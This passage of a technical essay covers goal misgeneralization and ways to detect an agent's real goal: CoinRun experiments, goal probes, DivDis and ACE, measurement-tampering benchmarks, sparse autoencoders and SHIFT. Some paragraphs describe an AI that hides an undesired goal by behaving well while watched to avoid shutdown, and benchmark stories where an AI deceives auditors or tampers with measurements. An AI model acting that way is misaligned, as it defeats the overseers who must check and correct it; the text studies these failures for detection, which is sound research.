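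None of these replies has general support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no agreed way to separate the causes that fix content from those that don't. The philosopher Frances Egan, commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, wrote that the available accounts based on information or function do not pick out fine-grained, determinate content.

Predicting what an agent will do, though, doesn't require settling what its internal states mean. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and they determine how the agent would act on a level with a moved coin, apart from any randomness in its choice of actions, even if nobody ever builds such a level. Brown and Young treat goals in roughly this way, as preferences that an agent shows in evaluation mazes outside its training. In this sense, the CoinRun agent was already disposed to run to the right before anyone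 moved the coin, but the ordinary levels didn't reveal it.

The disposition may not match any label the researchers had in mind. The permeable wall showed that "reach the wall" was wrong for the actor, although it had fitted every earlier observation. In another example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to go to a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

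*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also tested agents on a green line and a red line. Their choices between these lines were clearly correlated with their choices between the yellow gem and the red line, because a screen makes yellow by combining red and green light. An agent that detects its goal through the green channel detects the yellow gem but not the red line, and so appears to prefer the colour. An agent that uses the red channel detects both objects, and may go to the line as if it preferred the shape. The apparent preference for shape came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel, so neither "yellow" nor "line" would have correctly described what an agent pursued.

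So an agent can have a definite behavior in every possible situation even if no single description of its goal is best. "Goes right" and "goes to the far right edge of the world" would both describe the CoinRun agent until someone built a level that distinguished them. An agent could also pursue the coin when it was close and the end of the level when it wasn't. We would then learn more from how far it would detour to reach each one than from asking which is its real goal.

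### Reading goals from weights

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measurements of goal-directedness can't be objective. One reason they give is that a more detailed description can always split one candidate goal into several. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They also argue that different networks can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, so a pattern found in one network may be absent from another.

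Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals can be read from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. This avoided one of the usual labelling problems, because they knew which task each network had learned. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. When there were enough networks for a reliable estimate, the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, and that most pairs of goals cannot be told apart this way because so many different weights can produce each goal.

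The result is weaker evidence against goal probes than this suggests. The classifiers read raw weights, while a probe reads activations, and very different lists of weights can produce the same function. In a linear network with a hidden layer, for example, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged, as does swapping two hidden units. A classifier trained on up to 1,000 such lists might not learn to ignore these differences, even though the weights should contain enough information to identify the task. The weights determine how a network performs, and running it on a few examples from both tasks would show which one it had learned.

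The "goals" were also binary classification tasks, and none of the networks acted in an environment or had to choose between outcomes. The experiment suggests that a goal classifier trained on a population of networks may find nothing, even with correct labels, but it doesn't establish that an agent's activations contain no information about what it is pursuing.

### Reading goals from a language model in a grid

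Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed activations in an agent that chooses actions. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid, with walls and a marked goal square, and asked it to move to the goal one step at a time.

The probe received the model's activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square gave a decoded map. A nonlinear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% on grids of 11 by 11, where a linear probe classified only 39.1% correctly. The nonlinear probe found between 83% and 99% of the goal squares, depending on grid size, but also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best single guess at the goal's position was on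 average less than two steps off. So the activations contained the goal's location, but only approximately and not in a form that a linear probe could read well.

To find out whether the model acted on this information, Arghal and colleagues compared its moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map, which suggests that some mistakes came from the model's inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

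This comparison is suggestive but has no clear baseline. On an open grid, two of the four moves are often optimal, so a random move has a good chance of counting as correct. On the most maze-like grids, where fewer moves are optimal, the share of mistakes that the decoded map could explain fell to 37.4%. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than the decoded map.

Interventions gave less support. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer, at the text positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. The probes could decode the goal's location from the activations at those positions, but the researchers could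 not show that the model used that information there. They describe the causal link as an open problem.

Even a successful intervention would have shown only that the model used the location of the marked square. The researchers always prompted the model to go to that square, so "the marked square" and "the square the model is trying to reach" always coincided in the probe's data. Some of the behavioural tests began to separate the two. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In those runs the model may have been partly pursuing the key. The map probe could not have detected this because it had no label for a square containing a key.

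## What counts as data that separates the two goals

To tell apart two goals that give the same labels in training, a researcher needs labelled data in which their labels differ. This requires a separating state, such as a moment on a level with the coin in the middle, and a *verdict*, the information about which of the two labels is right in that state. The state and the verdict can come from different sources. Unlabelled screenshots with moved coins contain separating states but no verdicts. A million correct labels from ordinary levels contain no verdicts either, because every one of them is correct under both goals. That is why the code-checking agent described by Friedl and colleagues could still go wrong after training on error-free labels.

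We can use the game program to check a probe that should detect whether the coin is near, but not a probe of the agent's goal.

### How many verdicts it takes

Suppose that k candidate labels agree on all the data so far. A yes-or-no verdict on a new state rules out every candidate that gives the other answer. The larger group may be the one that survives, so a single verdict can't be guaranteed to remove more than half. To be sure of ending with one candidate, a researcher needs n verdicts with

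2ⁿ ≥ k

Two candidates need one verdict and eight need at least three.

The coin in CoinRun is yellow, round and at the end of the level. A probe fitted to ordinary levels might respond to an object with any one of these properties (three candidates), with a given pair of them (three more), with all three, or with at least one of the three. That makes eight. If the designers mean a yellow, round object wherever it stands, three well-chosen states settle the matter:

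| Object in the new state | Verdict | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and round, in mid-level | yes | yellow; round; yellow and round; at least one of the three |
| Yellow and square, in mid-level | no | round; yellow and round |
| Blue and round, in mid-level | no | yellow and round |

The first row, the usual level with a moved coin, leaves four of the eight candidates. The order also matters, because starting with the yellow square would rule out only two, and separating the remaining six would take at least three more verdicts.

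All this assumes that the list of candidates is given. If the right label could be any pattern of yes and no over m new states, there are 2ᵐ candidates, and the researcher needs all m verdicts, because a verdict in one state gives no information about the others. A few verdicts are enough only if the list has already been narrowed, usually by the inductive bias of the method that produced it, and includes the right label.

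### Moving the coin

The researcher changes the level generator to move the coin, which produces states that separate the two goals. The label for the coin's location comes from the game program. If someone trains an agent on these levels, the reward function also provides a label.

Even a small share of training data that separates the two goals can change which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. With a share of just 2%, the agents missed the coin far less often on the test levels, and larger shares reduced the misses further.

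Shah and colleagues instead trained an agent with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level, and it then collected coins anywhere. The coin stayed near its usual place at the end of the level, but they drew positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so it would have been short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels.

Small displacements don't always work. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let it appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

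Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested what share of training levels must distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, using three environments where a mouse moves through a maze. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the mouse kept pursuing the proxy in two of the environments until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough. A theorem in the paper shows why a small share can be too little. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the levels is distinguishing, the average return of an agent that always pursues the proxy is at most α below the best possible. Training that gets within α of the best possible return may therefore produce that agent.

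Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by changing which levels the agent trains on. A search algorithm looks for levels with high *regret*, the best return possible on a level minus the return the agent gets. A mouse that runs to an empty corner gets 0 where 1 was possible, so the algorithm keeps that level and trains the agent on it again. With this method, in the maze with cheese in the corner, it was enough for 1% of training levels to be distinguishing ones. The strongest version succeeded in all three environments at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000. It calculated the best possible return exactly, which would be hard outside a small maze. A version that estimated it from past play did worse than ordinary training in one environment. The method does not require knowing the proxy in advance, but it does assume that the reward function is reliable on the distinguishing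 levels the search finds.

These figures come from training an agent, which changes the network and can create a coin detector where there was none. A probe can only use the activations the network already produces, so the share of separating states it needs may be lower than 2% or much higher. In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, the scores of ordinary probes began to fall when a quarter of the sentences still separated the two concepts. Adding moved coins to training also produces a different agent. This may be a good way to get an agent that pursues coins, but it doesn't reveal what the original agent was pursuing.

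Someone must also think to move the coin. Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty is that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment. They imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns the goal of booking restaurants instead of the intended goal of arranging meetings wherever the user prefers. Hardly anyone at that time would have thought to include a state that separated the two goals.

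### Exceptions already in the data

Sometimes the data already contains a few separating states by accident. Suppose a fault in the level generator occasionally puts the coin in the middle of a level, so that 10 of 10,000 saved states are separating states, and the program labels them correctly. A probe that follows the level end gets only those 10 wrong and scores 99.9%. A coin probe that gets those 10 right but makes 11 errors on ordinary states would rank below it.

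The standard response is *reweighting*, which makes each exception count w times. The score of the level-end probe becomes

9,990 / (9,990 + 10w)

This is 99.9% for w = 1, 90.9% for w = 100 and 50% for w = 999, where the exceptions count for as much as all the other data combined. A perfect coin probe scores 100% at every w, so the gap between the two grows from 0.1 to 50 percentage points.

Reweighting adds no new verdicts, though. At w = 999, ten states determine half of the score, and one wrong label among them moves it by five points. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 40 equally weighted states. If all ten exceptions come from one level where the coin stood on a ledge, "coin" and "ledge" may still coincide in them.

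Whether reweighting helps also depends on how the researcher fits the probe. A maximum-margin probe must meet the same conditions whether a state has weight 1 or weight 999. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the probe followed the level end when the network stored it three times as strongly as the coin. If we add a single exception labelled "near", with activations (1, 0), the conditions include b ≤ −1 and w₁ + b ≥ 1. Then w₁ must be at least 2, and the shortest weight vector that meets the conditions is (2, 0), a pure coin probe. One exception of ordinary weight is therefore enough in this simple case. Reweighting matters when strong regularization or early stopping would otherwise let the probe misclassify ten states in 10,000.

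An agent's training can also include exceptions that have too little effect on what it learns. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them. Although the rewards distinguished apples from shields, in longer episodes the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result.

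Someone has to find the exceptions before reweighting them. This is easy for the coin and the level end, because the program can compare the two labels, but harder when nobody has thought of the proxy. Asking for more labels wherever the probe is unsure fails, as *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows with a small maximum-margin example. A classifier that has learned a misleading feature can be highly confident and wrong on just the cases that would expose it. A probe that follows the level end, for example, gives a confident "not near" beside a coin in mid-level.

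*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses a signal that works better. It alters the training inputs in a fixed way and checks which of a fully trained classifier's answers change. Answers tend to stay the same for examples that follow the misleading pattern, because the classifier fits them with one shared rule, but flip far more often for the exceptions, which it fits one by one. The method was tested on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Rebalancing the training data with the exceptions it found raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the researcher knew the groups. The method can only find exceptions already present in the labelled data, so it would have found none if every water bird had appeared against water and every land bird against land.

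### Separating states without labels

Unlabelled separating states are often easy to collect. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use them to produce the candidates first and ask for a verdict afterwards. Their method, DivDis, gives one network two output heads. Suppose the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. Both heads learn to label these correctly. On a second set of unlabelled pictures, which may include cows in the desert, training pushes the answers of the two heads towards statistical independence by minimising their mutual information:

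I = Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) log [p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / (p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂))]

The mutual information between the two heads' answers is zero when one head's answer carries no information about the other's. Rewarding disagreement would work less well, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would disagree everywhere while using the same feature. If training succeeds, one head learns to classify the animal and the other the background. The researcher then obtains labels for the pictures on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that classifies them correctly.

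In one test, every input combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled data, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. On new combinations, earlier methods did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75%. One label was enough to choose between the heads, as the counting rule suggests for two candidates. In tasks with complete correlation, DivDis with 4 labels from the new data outperformed two fine-tuning methods that had 128.

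A person can also choose between the two heads without providing a label. Lee and colleagues made heat maps for both heads on a picture from the original, ambiguous data. The maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose at a glance. Making the heads differ had still required the unlabelled combinations.

The two labels also had to differ on the right proportion of examples. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the labels agreed in the unlabelled data. DivDis did best when the labels agreed half the time, while a rival method that trains its models to disagree everywhere did best when the labels never agreed. A method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best proportion, and both methods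 fell to chance as agreement approached 100%.

The choice of network also mattered. Using the second-best architecture or pretraining lowered scores by up to 20 points, and Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data to make either of two architectures succeed while the other performed at chance. Asking for more than two candidates did not meaningfully improve results. All these tests assumed an oracle that picked the best candidate, so the losses arose because the right label was not among the candidates.

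Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, replace the fixed proportion with an adjustable one. The user sets a minimum share of cases on which the candidates differ. With 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a minimum of 10%, the method picks the 100 on which the heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree confidently on those, but not on the rest. The setting still has to be roughly right. A version that assumed 10% did best when the true share was 10%, while one that assumed 50% did best when the true share was 50% or more and poorly when it was lower. Daniels and colleagues state that complete correlation leaves the intended concept underspecified, and that a small number of labels must select it from the candidates.

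An earlier form of this method produced the CoinRun agent that went back for a coin it had passed. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes how the agent first trained on ordinary levels with rewards, then explored 50 levels with moved coins and no rewards, saving images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm used these images to form two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, which turned out to correspond to the coin and the right-hand end. A person could then compare one typical image for each hypothesis and choose between them, providing a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent took the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent.

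A variant that never received the person's bit pursued the average of the two hypotheses and took the coin in 65.42% of levels. So states that separate the two goals can be of some use even when no one says which goal is intended, at least if an agent can partly satisfy both. If getting the coin meant giving up the level end completely, averaging would give no reason to prefer the coin. The person's bit could identify the intended goal only because the algorithm had narrowed the possibilities to two, one of which was correct.

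An assumption can also be used to decide which goal is the intended one. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies pretrained language models that learn an unwanted trait, such as a harmful persona, along with their fine-tuning task. It assumes that the unwanted factor is less probable under the pretrained model and therefore has a larger effect on its weights. This is plausible for a persona that earlier safety training suppressed. A CoinRun agent that starts from random weights has no earlier training to make either goal less probable. If the intended behaviour were the less probable one in a pretrained model, the same rule would remove that behaviour instead.

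### Measurements that someone may have tampered with

A dataset can also separate the two goals only partly. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets based on the problem of the guarded diamond. The simplest consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault. The three measurements are the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". The intended label is whether the diamond is in the vault, and the proxy label is whether all three measurements are positive.

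In 5,000 trusted programs there is no tampering, and the labels for the two goals coincide. Another 20,000 programs are untrusted. In 8,000 of these, the diamond is present and all measurements are positive. In another 2,000, the diamond is gone but the measurements are still positive, for instance because someone has replaced it with an equally hard rock and rewritten the other two checks. These 2,000 programs separate the two goals, but the detector's training data don't mark them.

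A further 3,000 untrusted programs have inconsistent measurements, some positive and others negative. Something like tampering must have happened in these cases, and we can know this without inspecting the vault. Roger and colleagues fitted a probe to distinguish the inconsistent cases from the trusted ones, then used it on the cases where all measurements were positive. The inconsistent cases provide labels for failed tampering, which help identify successful tampering only if the two look alike in the network's activations.

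This probe did better than simple baselines on the diamond programs and on two of the other datasets. On the last dataset, where the task is to judge whether a computer program is correct, no technique came close to a detector trained on the true answers. That dataset contains no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, and the network was poor at predicting the measurements.

In one dataset of stories, an AI plans to reach a profit target, but in some stories it plans to deceive the auditors instead. Roger and colleagues fitted a probe only to trusted stories, with no verdicts on the others, and it ranked real successes above fake ones less than half the time. Some feature that fitted the trusted stories tended to favor fake successes in the others, and accuracy on the trusted stories could not have revealed this.

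### Agents whose goals are known

A probe for a goal needs examples of different goals, which other agents can provide. Brown and Young built the kind of collection this would take, though they did not fit probes. They tested each of their 298 maze agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. In a maze with two objects, the two candidate goals lead to different actions, so the agent's choice indicates which goal it is pursuing.

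Skipping the episodes and labelling each agent with the goal it was trained for would save work, but it is risky because agents trained to reach a red cross don't always prefer red crosses to everything else. In the experiment, agents trained to reach an object of one colour and shape tended to pursue other objects of the same shape more than objects of the same colour. Agents trained on two goals in succession kept preferences from the first stage after the second.

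A goal probe would also need many agents for each goal. With one agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues the level end, the label "pursues the coin" matches "is the first agent" in every state, so a probe can fit it using any difference between the two networks. Comparing activations across networks is also difficult because the same unit can have different functions in each. Agents copied from a common ancestor may be easier to compare. Brown and Young made 96 of their agents by copying 12 trained ones and giving each copy a second goal. Even then, using the probe on a new agent assumes that it represents its goal as the others do.

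Researchers can also try to create separating states inside the network by editing activations, for example by switching on the coin and leaving the level end off. To do this they must already know which direction represents the coin. If they take it from a probe fitted to ambiguous data, the direction may be (1, 1) in the two-coordinate example, and moving along it changes both coordinates together. Roger and colleagues avoided part of this problem because they knew the measurement label in the untrusted cases, where it sometimes differs from the truth. They estimated a direction for the label from the difference in average activations, erased it, and then fitted a probe to the trusted cases. The diamond was there in 8,000 of the 10,000 cases with all measurements positive and in almost none of the others, so the erased direction must have carried much of the truth as well. The technique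 overtook the others when fake successes were common relative to real ones, as one would expect if the erased direction carries less of the truth when measurements and truth are less correlated.

### If someone has to watch the agent choose anyway

To label separating states by what a CoinRun agent pursues, a researcher has to put the agent on a level with a moved coin and see where it goes. The simulator can't supply these labels, and neither can the person in the ACE experiment, whose one bit of information was about what the designers wanted. But watching the agent already answers the question the probe was meant to answer, so the probe looks redundant.

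The objection is weak for a probe that detects whether the coin is near. The simulator already provides the coin's position, but the probe can show whether the network's activations contain it, which watching the agent doesn't settle. The objection is serious for a probe of the agent's goal, because behaviour on a few well-designed levels is direct evidence of that goal and easy to get. The evidence is especially good if the agent has to make a detour for the coin, since it then can't collect the coin by accident.

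A probe could still be useful where nobody can test the agent's choice. A wrong choice might do irreversible damage, the opportunity might arise only once, or an overseer might need the answer before the agent acts. The researcher would fit the probe in situations where the agent's choices are observable and read it in situations where they aren't. As with any goal probe, this requires several agents or an agent whose goal varies.

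The reply assumes that the pattern that accompanied a goal in the tested situations also accompanies it in untested ones. There is a particular reason to doubt this for a capable agent. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that pursues an undesired goal but behaves as intended throughout training, because it knows that bad behaviour might get it shut down. For such a system, "pursues the intended goal" and "acts on the intended goal while someone can check" predict the same choice in every situation a researcher can observe. Labels taken from those choices fit both descriptions, so a probe trained on them could be detecting either one.

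The probe would also have to predict better than the simpler forecast that the agent will keep choosing as it has so far. An agent might take the coin on all 50 test levels, for example. If its failure rate on levels of that kind were above about 5.8%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. A probe adds information only where its reading differs from this forecast, and if the situation cannot be tested, nobody can find out which was right.

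A researcher can make a partial check by fitting the probe on some kinds of test, such as platform levels, and trying it on another, such as mazes. Success would be evidence that the probe's reading carries over from one kind of situation to another, but not direct evidence that it carries over from situations where someone can check the agent's choice to situations where nobody can.

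## Finding features without labels and then naming them

The methods so far all need a labelled case in which the goal and the proxy differ, or a substitute for one. The most ambitious substitute is to judge a network's features instead of its states. A researcher breaks the activations into features without using labels, and a person then decides which features belong to the intended goal. For a CoinRun probe, the person would keep a feature that responds to coins and discard one that responds to the final wall, even if every level in the data had its coin at the wall. This works only if learning without labels produces separate features for the coin and the wall, and the person can tell which is which.

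### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single units in a network seldom correspond to single concepts, so the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are directions in the space of activations. The autoencoder describes each list of activations h as a sum of a few of them:

f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b

The first line computes how strongly each feature is active. The second adds up the features' directions d₁ to d_m, each of length 1, in those proportions. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimise

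‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction ĥ. The second penalises active features, so most strengths end up at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features. The dictionary is usually much longer than h. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 times as many features as h has entries. The loss uses no labels, so nobody has to choose in advance which concepts to look for.

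### Why unlabelled data are not enough on their own

An older result shows that such a method must rely on assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's size and colour. In a *disentangled* representation, a change in one factor changes only one number.

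Suppose images vary in two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each following the standard bell curve. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. A program that draws this second pair and converts it back into z₁ and z₂ produces the same images with the same frequencies. The images therefore give no evidence of which pair generated them, and an algorithm that recovers the first pair fails to recover the second. Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density has infinitely many alternatives in which every new factor depends on every old one and the data have exactly the same distribution.

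They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods, six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels.

The theorem assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect something similar to hold for dependent ones. It also does not rule out methods with the right inductive bias. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that some models may naturally favour the true factors in practice. Sparsity is one such bias. If saws and enemies are each rare in a game, most states contain at most one of them, and the activations lie mainly along two separate directions. Rotated directions would need two active features where the original ones need one, so training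 a sparse autoencoder tends to favour the originals. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that, under some further conditions, the best sparse autoencoder fully recovers the true features in the limit where they are so rare that two are almost never active at once.

### Features that always occur together

The coin and the level end are rare too, but on ordinary levels neither occurs without the other. Take the earlier example of a layer with one coordinate for the coin and one for the level end, both of strength 1. Its activations are (1, 1) near the end of a level and (0, 0) elsewhere. Two dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly:

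| Dictionary | Strengths at (1, 1) | Sparsity penalty, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Coin (1, 0) and level end (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One merged feature, (1, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty favours the merged feature, so it selects a dictionary with no separate coin feature for a person to keep. Moving the coin in some levels would change this, because among two-feature dictionaries that reconstruct (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) exactly, the one with a coin feature and a level-end feature has the lowest sparsity penalty.

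Features that only partly overlap cause a milder problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from two known features, one of which was active 20% of the time when the other was active and 10% of the time when it was not. An autoencoder with room for both features learned them correctly, but one with room for only one could mix some of the second feature into the first to lower its reconstruction error. They also found signs of this mixing in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including one with 65,536 features.

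A larger autoencoder does not help when one feature occurs only alongside another. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that, in a toy model, an autoencoder perfectly recovered four features that occurred independently. When one of them occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder merged both directions into the more specific feature and stopped using the general one in those cases, because training penalizes one active feature less than two.

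Training the autoencoder twice and comparing the results might help a researcher spot bad features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs yield nearly the same dictionary and the same active features, apart from their order and signs. It proves that this holds under several conditions, including that no two features in the dictionary always occur together. Real autoencoders are less consistent. When a standard version was trained twice on the language model Pythia-160M, the number of active features the two runs shared was about 40% of the number active in either. The most stable variant reached 63%.

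Even perfect stability would not reveal a merged coin feature, because every run could find the same one. The condition concerns features in the learned dictionary, where the merged feature counts as one, so there is no second feature for it to coincide with. Nelson and colleagues say that agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the true concepts but does not prove that a method has recovered them.

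### Learning from differences between states

*Sparse shift autoencoders* come with a stronger guarantee. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, take pairs of texts and train the autoencoder on the difference between their activations,

δ = h(x′) − h(x)

Two texts usually share some concepts, so the difference between them should involve fewer concepts than either text does. The autoencoder's encoder and decoder are linear apart from constant terms. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average size of the codes below a fixed limit, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each difference with few changes.

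The proof first shows that if the network stores concepts linearly and the changes are varied enough, good reconstruction determines the concepts up to a linear mixture. A learned number might still be, for example, the coin plus twice the level end. Sparsity then rules out these mixtures, because a mixture spreads a change in one concept over several learned numbers, which makes the code less sparse on average than the true one.

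The second stage needs what Joshi and colleagues call *sufficient support variability*. Let V be the set of all concepts that ever change, and let S be the set that changes in a particular pair. Then, for every concept k in V,

the union of all sets S that do not contain k = V without k

The condition requires that, for any two concepts, some pairs differ in the first but not the second, and others differ in the second but not the first. A pair may differ in several concepts at once. With three concepts, for example, the condition holds if every pair differs in exactly two of them and all three combinations occur. The concepts may also be correlated.

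Now let V consist of "coin near" and "level end near". On ordinary levels, either both change between two states or neither does, so S is either the full set or empty. The condition fails because the only set that leaves out "coin near" is the empty one, which does not contain "level end near". Every nonzero change is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so a code that records only the sum of the two concepts can reconstruct every change from a single number, and the method favors that code.

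One kind of separating state is enough to fix this. Suppose the data also include a state with the coin near and the level end far away, (1, 0). It differs from (0, 0) only in the coin and from (1, 1) only in the level end. The condition now holds, although the theorem also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously, which they don't for simple yes-or-no concepts. The new state has to be in the data, but no one has to label it.

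The experiments fit this reading. On one set of word pairs with two correlated concepts, the shift autoencoder's features had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true concepts. GemmaScope, a widely used set of ordinary sparse autoencoders, scored 0.58, and a linear probe with access to labels scored 0.77. By design, though, each pair in that set changed at most one of the two concepts, so the pairs already separated the concepts.

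On more realistic data, the probes did better than the shift autoencoder. The probe scored 0.97 and the autoencoder 0.82 on biographies labelled with profession and gender, and 0.90 and 0.62 on examples of a model refusing requests. The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many features as there are changing concepts. Joshi and colleagues found that larger autoencoders matched the true concepts substantially less well, though their features were more useful for steering a model's output.

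### Two classifiers with the same answers

Even if the features do come out separately, a person still has to use them to work out what a network is doing. In 2024 Samuel Marks turned this into a precise problem, *discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers*. Two classifiers give the same answer on every input of some restricted kind, but only one reaches its answers in the intended way, so they will disagree on other inputs from the full task. The problem is to find out which classifier will be more accurate on those other inputs.

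The solver may examine the classifiers' activations but may not use any labelled example on which they disagree, since one such example would nearly give the answer away. The problem has two versions:

- In the *hard* version, the solver sees no task inputs on which the classifiers disagree, with or without labels. Unrelated text, such as the data that trained the underlying language model, is allowed.
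- In the *relaxed* version, the solver may see such inputs but not their correct labels.

In CoinRun, the relaxed version of the problem would include unlabeled states where the coin is not at the end of the level. The hard version would include no such states, labeled or not. The measurement-tampering datasets of Roger and colleagues fit the relaxed version, because their untrusted programs include undetected fakes.

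### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues had already tried a method called SHIFT on a simple case of the hard version. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. For training they kept only male professors and female nurses, so the two labels coincided perfectly. For testing they used a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The method went as follows:

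1. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using the ambiguous biographies.
2. They ran sparse autoencoders on many parts of the model and estimated how much the classifier's answers on the ambiguous biographies would change if each feature were zero. This left 67 influential features.
3. They looked at each of the 67, using the passages of text that activated it most strongly and the words whose predicted probability depended on it most.
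4. They judged that 55 had nothing to do with the task, mostly because they concerned gender, and set those to zero.
5. They fitted the classifier again to the same ambiguous biographies, with the 55 features still at zero.

The results on the balanced set show how completely the original classifier learned the wrong label. The last column follows from the two accuracies and the earlier formula for their difference, because gender and profession give different answers in exactly half of the balanced biographies.

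| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Follows profession when the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 25% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 85% |
| After fitting again | 93.1% | 52.0% | 91% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 94% |

SHIFT used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, yet it ended up about as accurate as a classifier trained on both. A person's judgement also worked as well as labels for choosing which features to remove. When Marks and colleagues instead removed the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set, profession accuracy was again 88.5%. Using features rather than single units mattered too. The researchers could not interpret single units well enough to tell which to remove, and even when they used the balanced set to choose 55 units, accuracy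 reached only 75.5%.

The two-coordinate example shows why fitting again helps. With equal strengths, the maximum-margin probe is w = (1, 1) and b = −1. Removing the level-end coordinate changes the activations near a coin to (1, 0). The probe's score there falls from +1 to 0, which is on the boundary, because the probe weighted both coordinates equally. Fitting again gives w = (2, 0), and the score returns to +1.

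In this example, setting the level-end feature to zero creates an internal state that represents the coin without the level end, although no such level exists. As discussed earlier, editing activations required already knowing the coin's direction. The most important thing a sparse autoencoder adds is that it can supply candidate directions without labels. But the network may respond oddly to internal states it never encountered in training, and another part of the network can do the same job as the zeroed feature.

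*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, a 2025 method by Casademunt and colleagues, applies the same idea earlier, removing the unwanted directions throughout fine-tuning so that the model cannot learn to rely on them. A person, or something acting for one, still has to say which directions are unwanted.

### Simpler ways to get the same result

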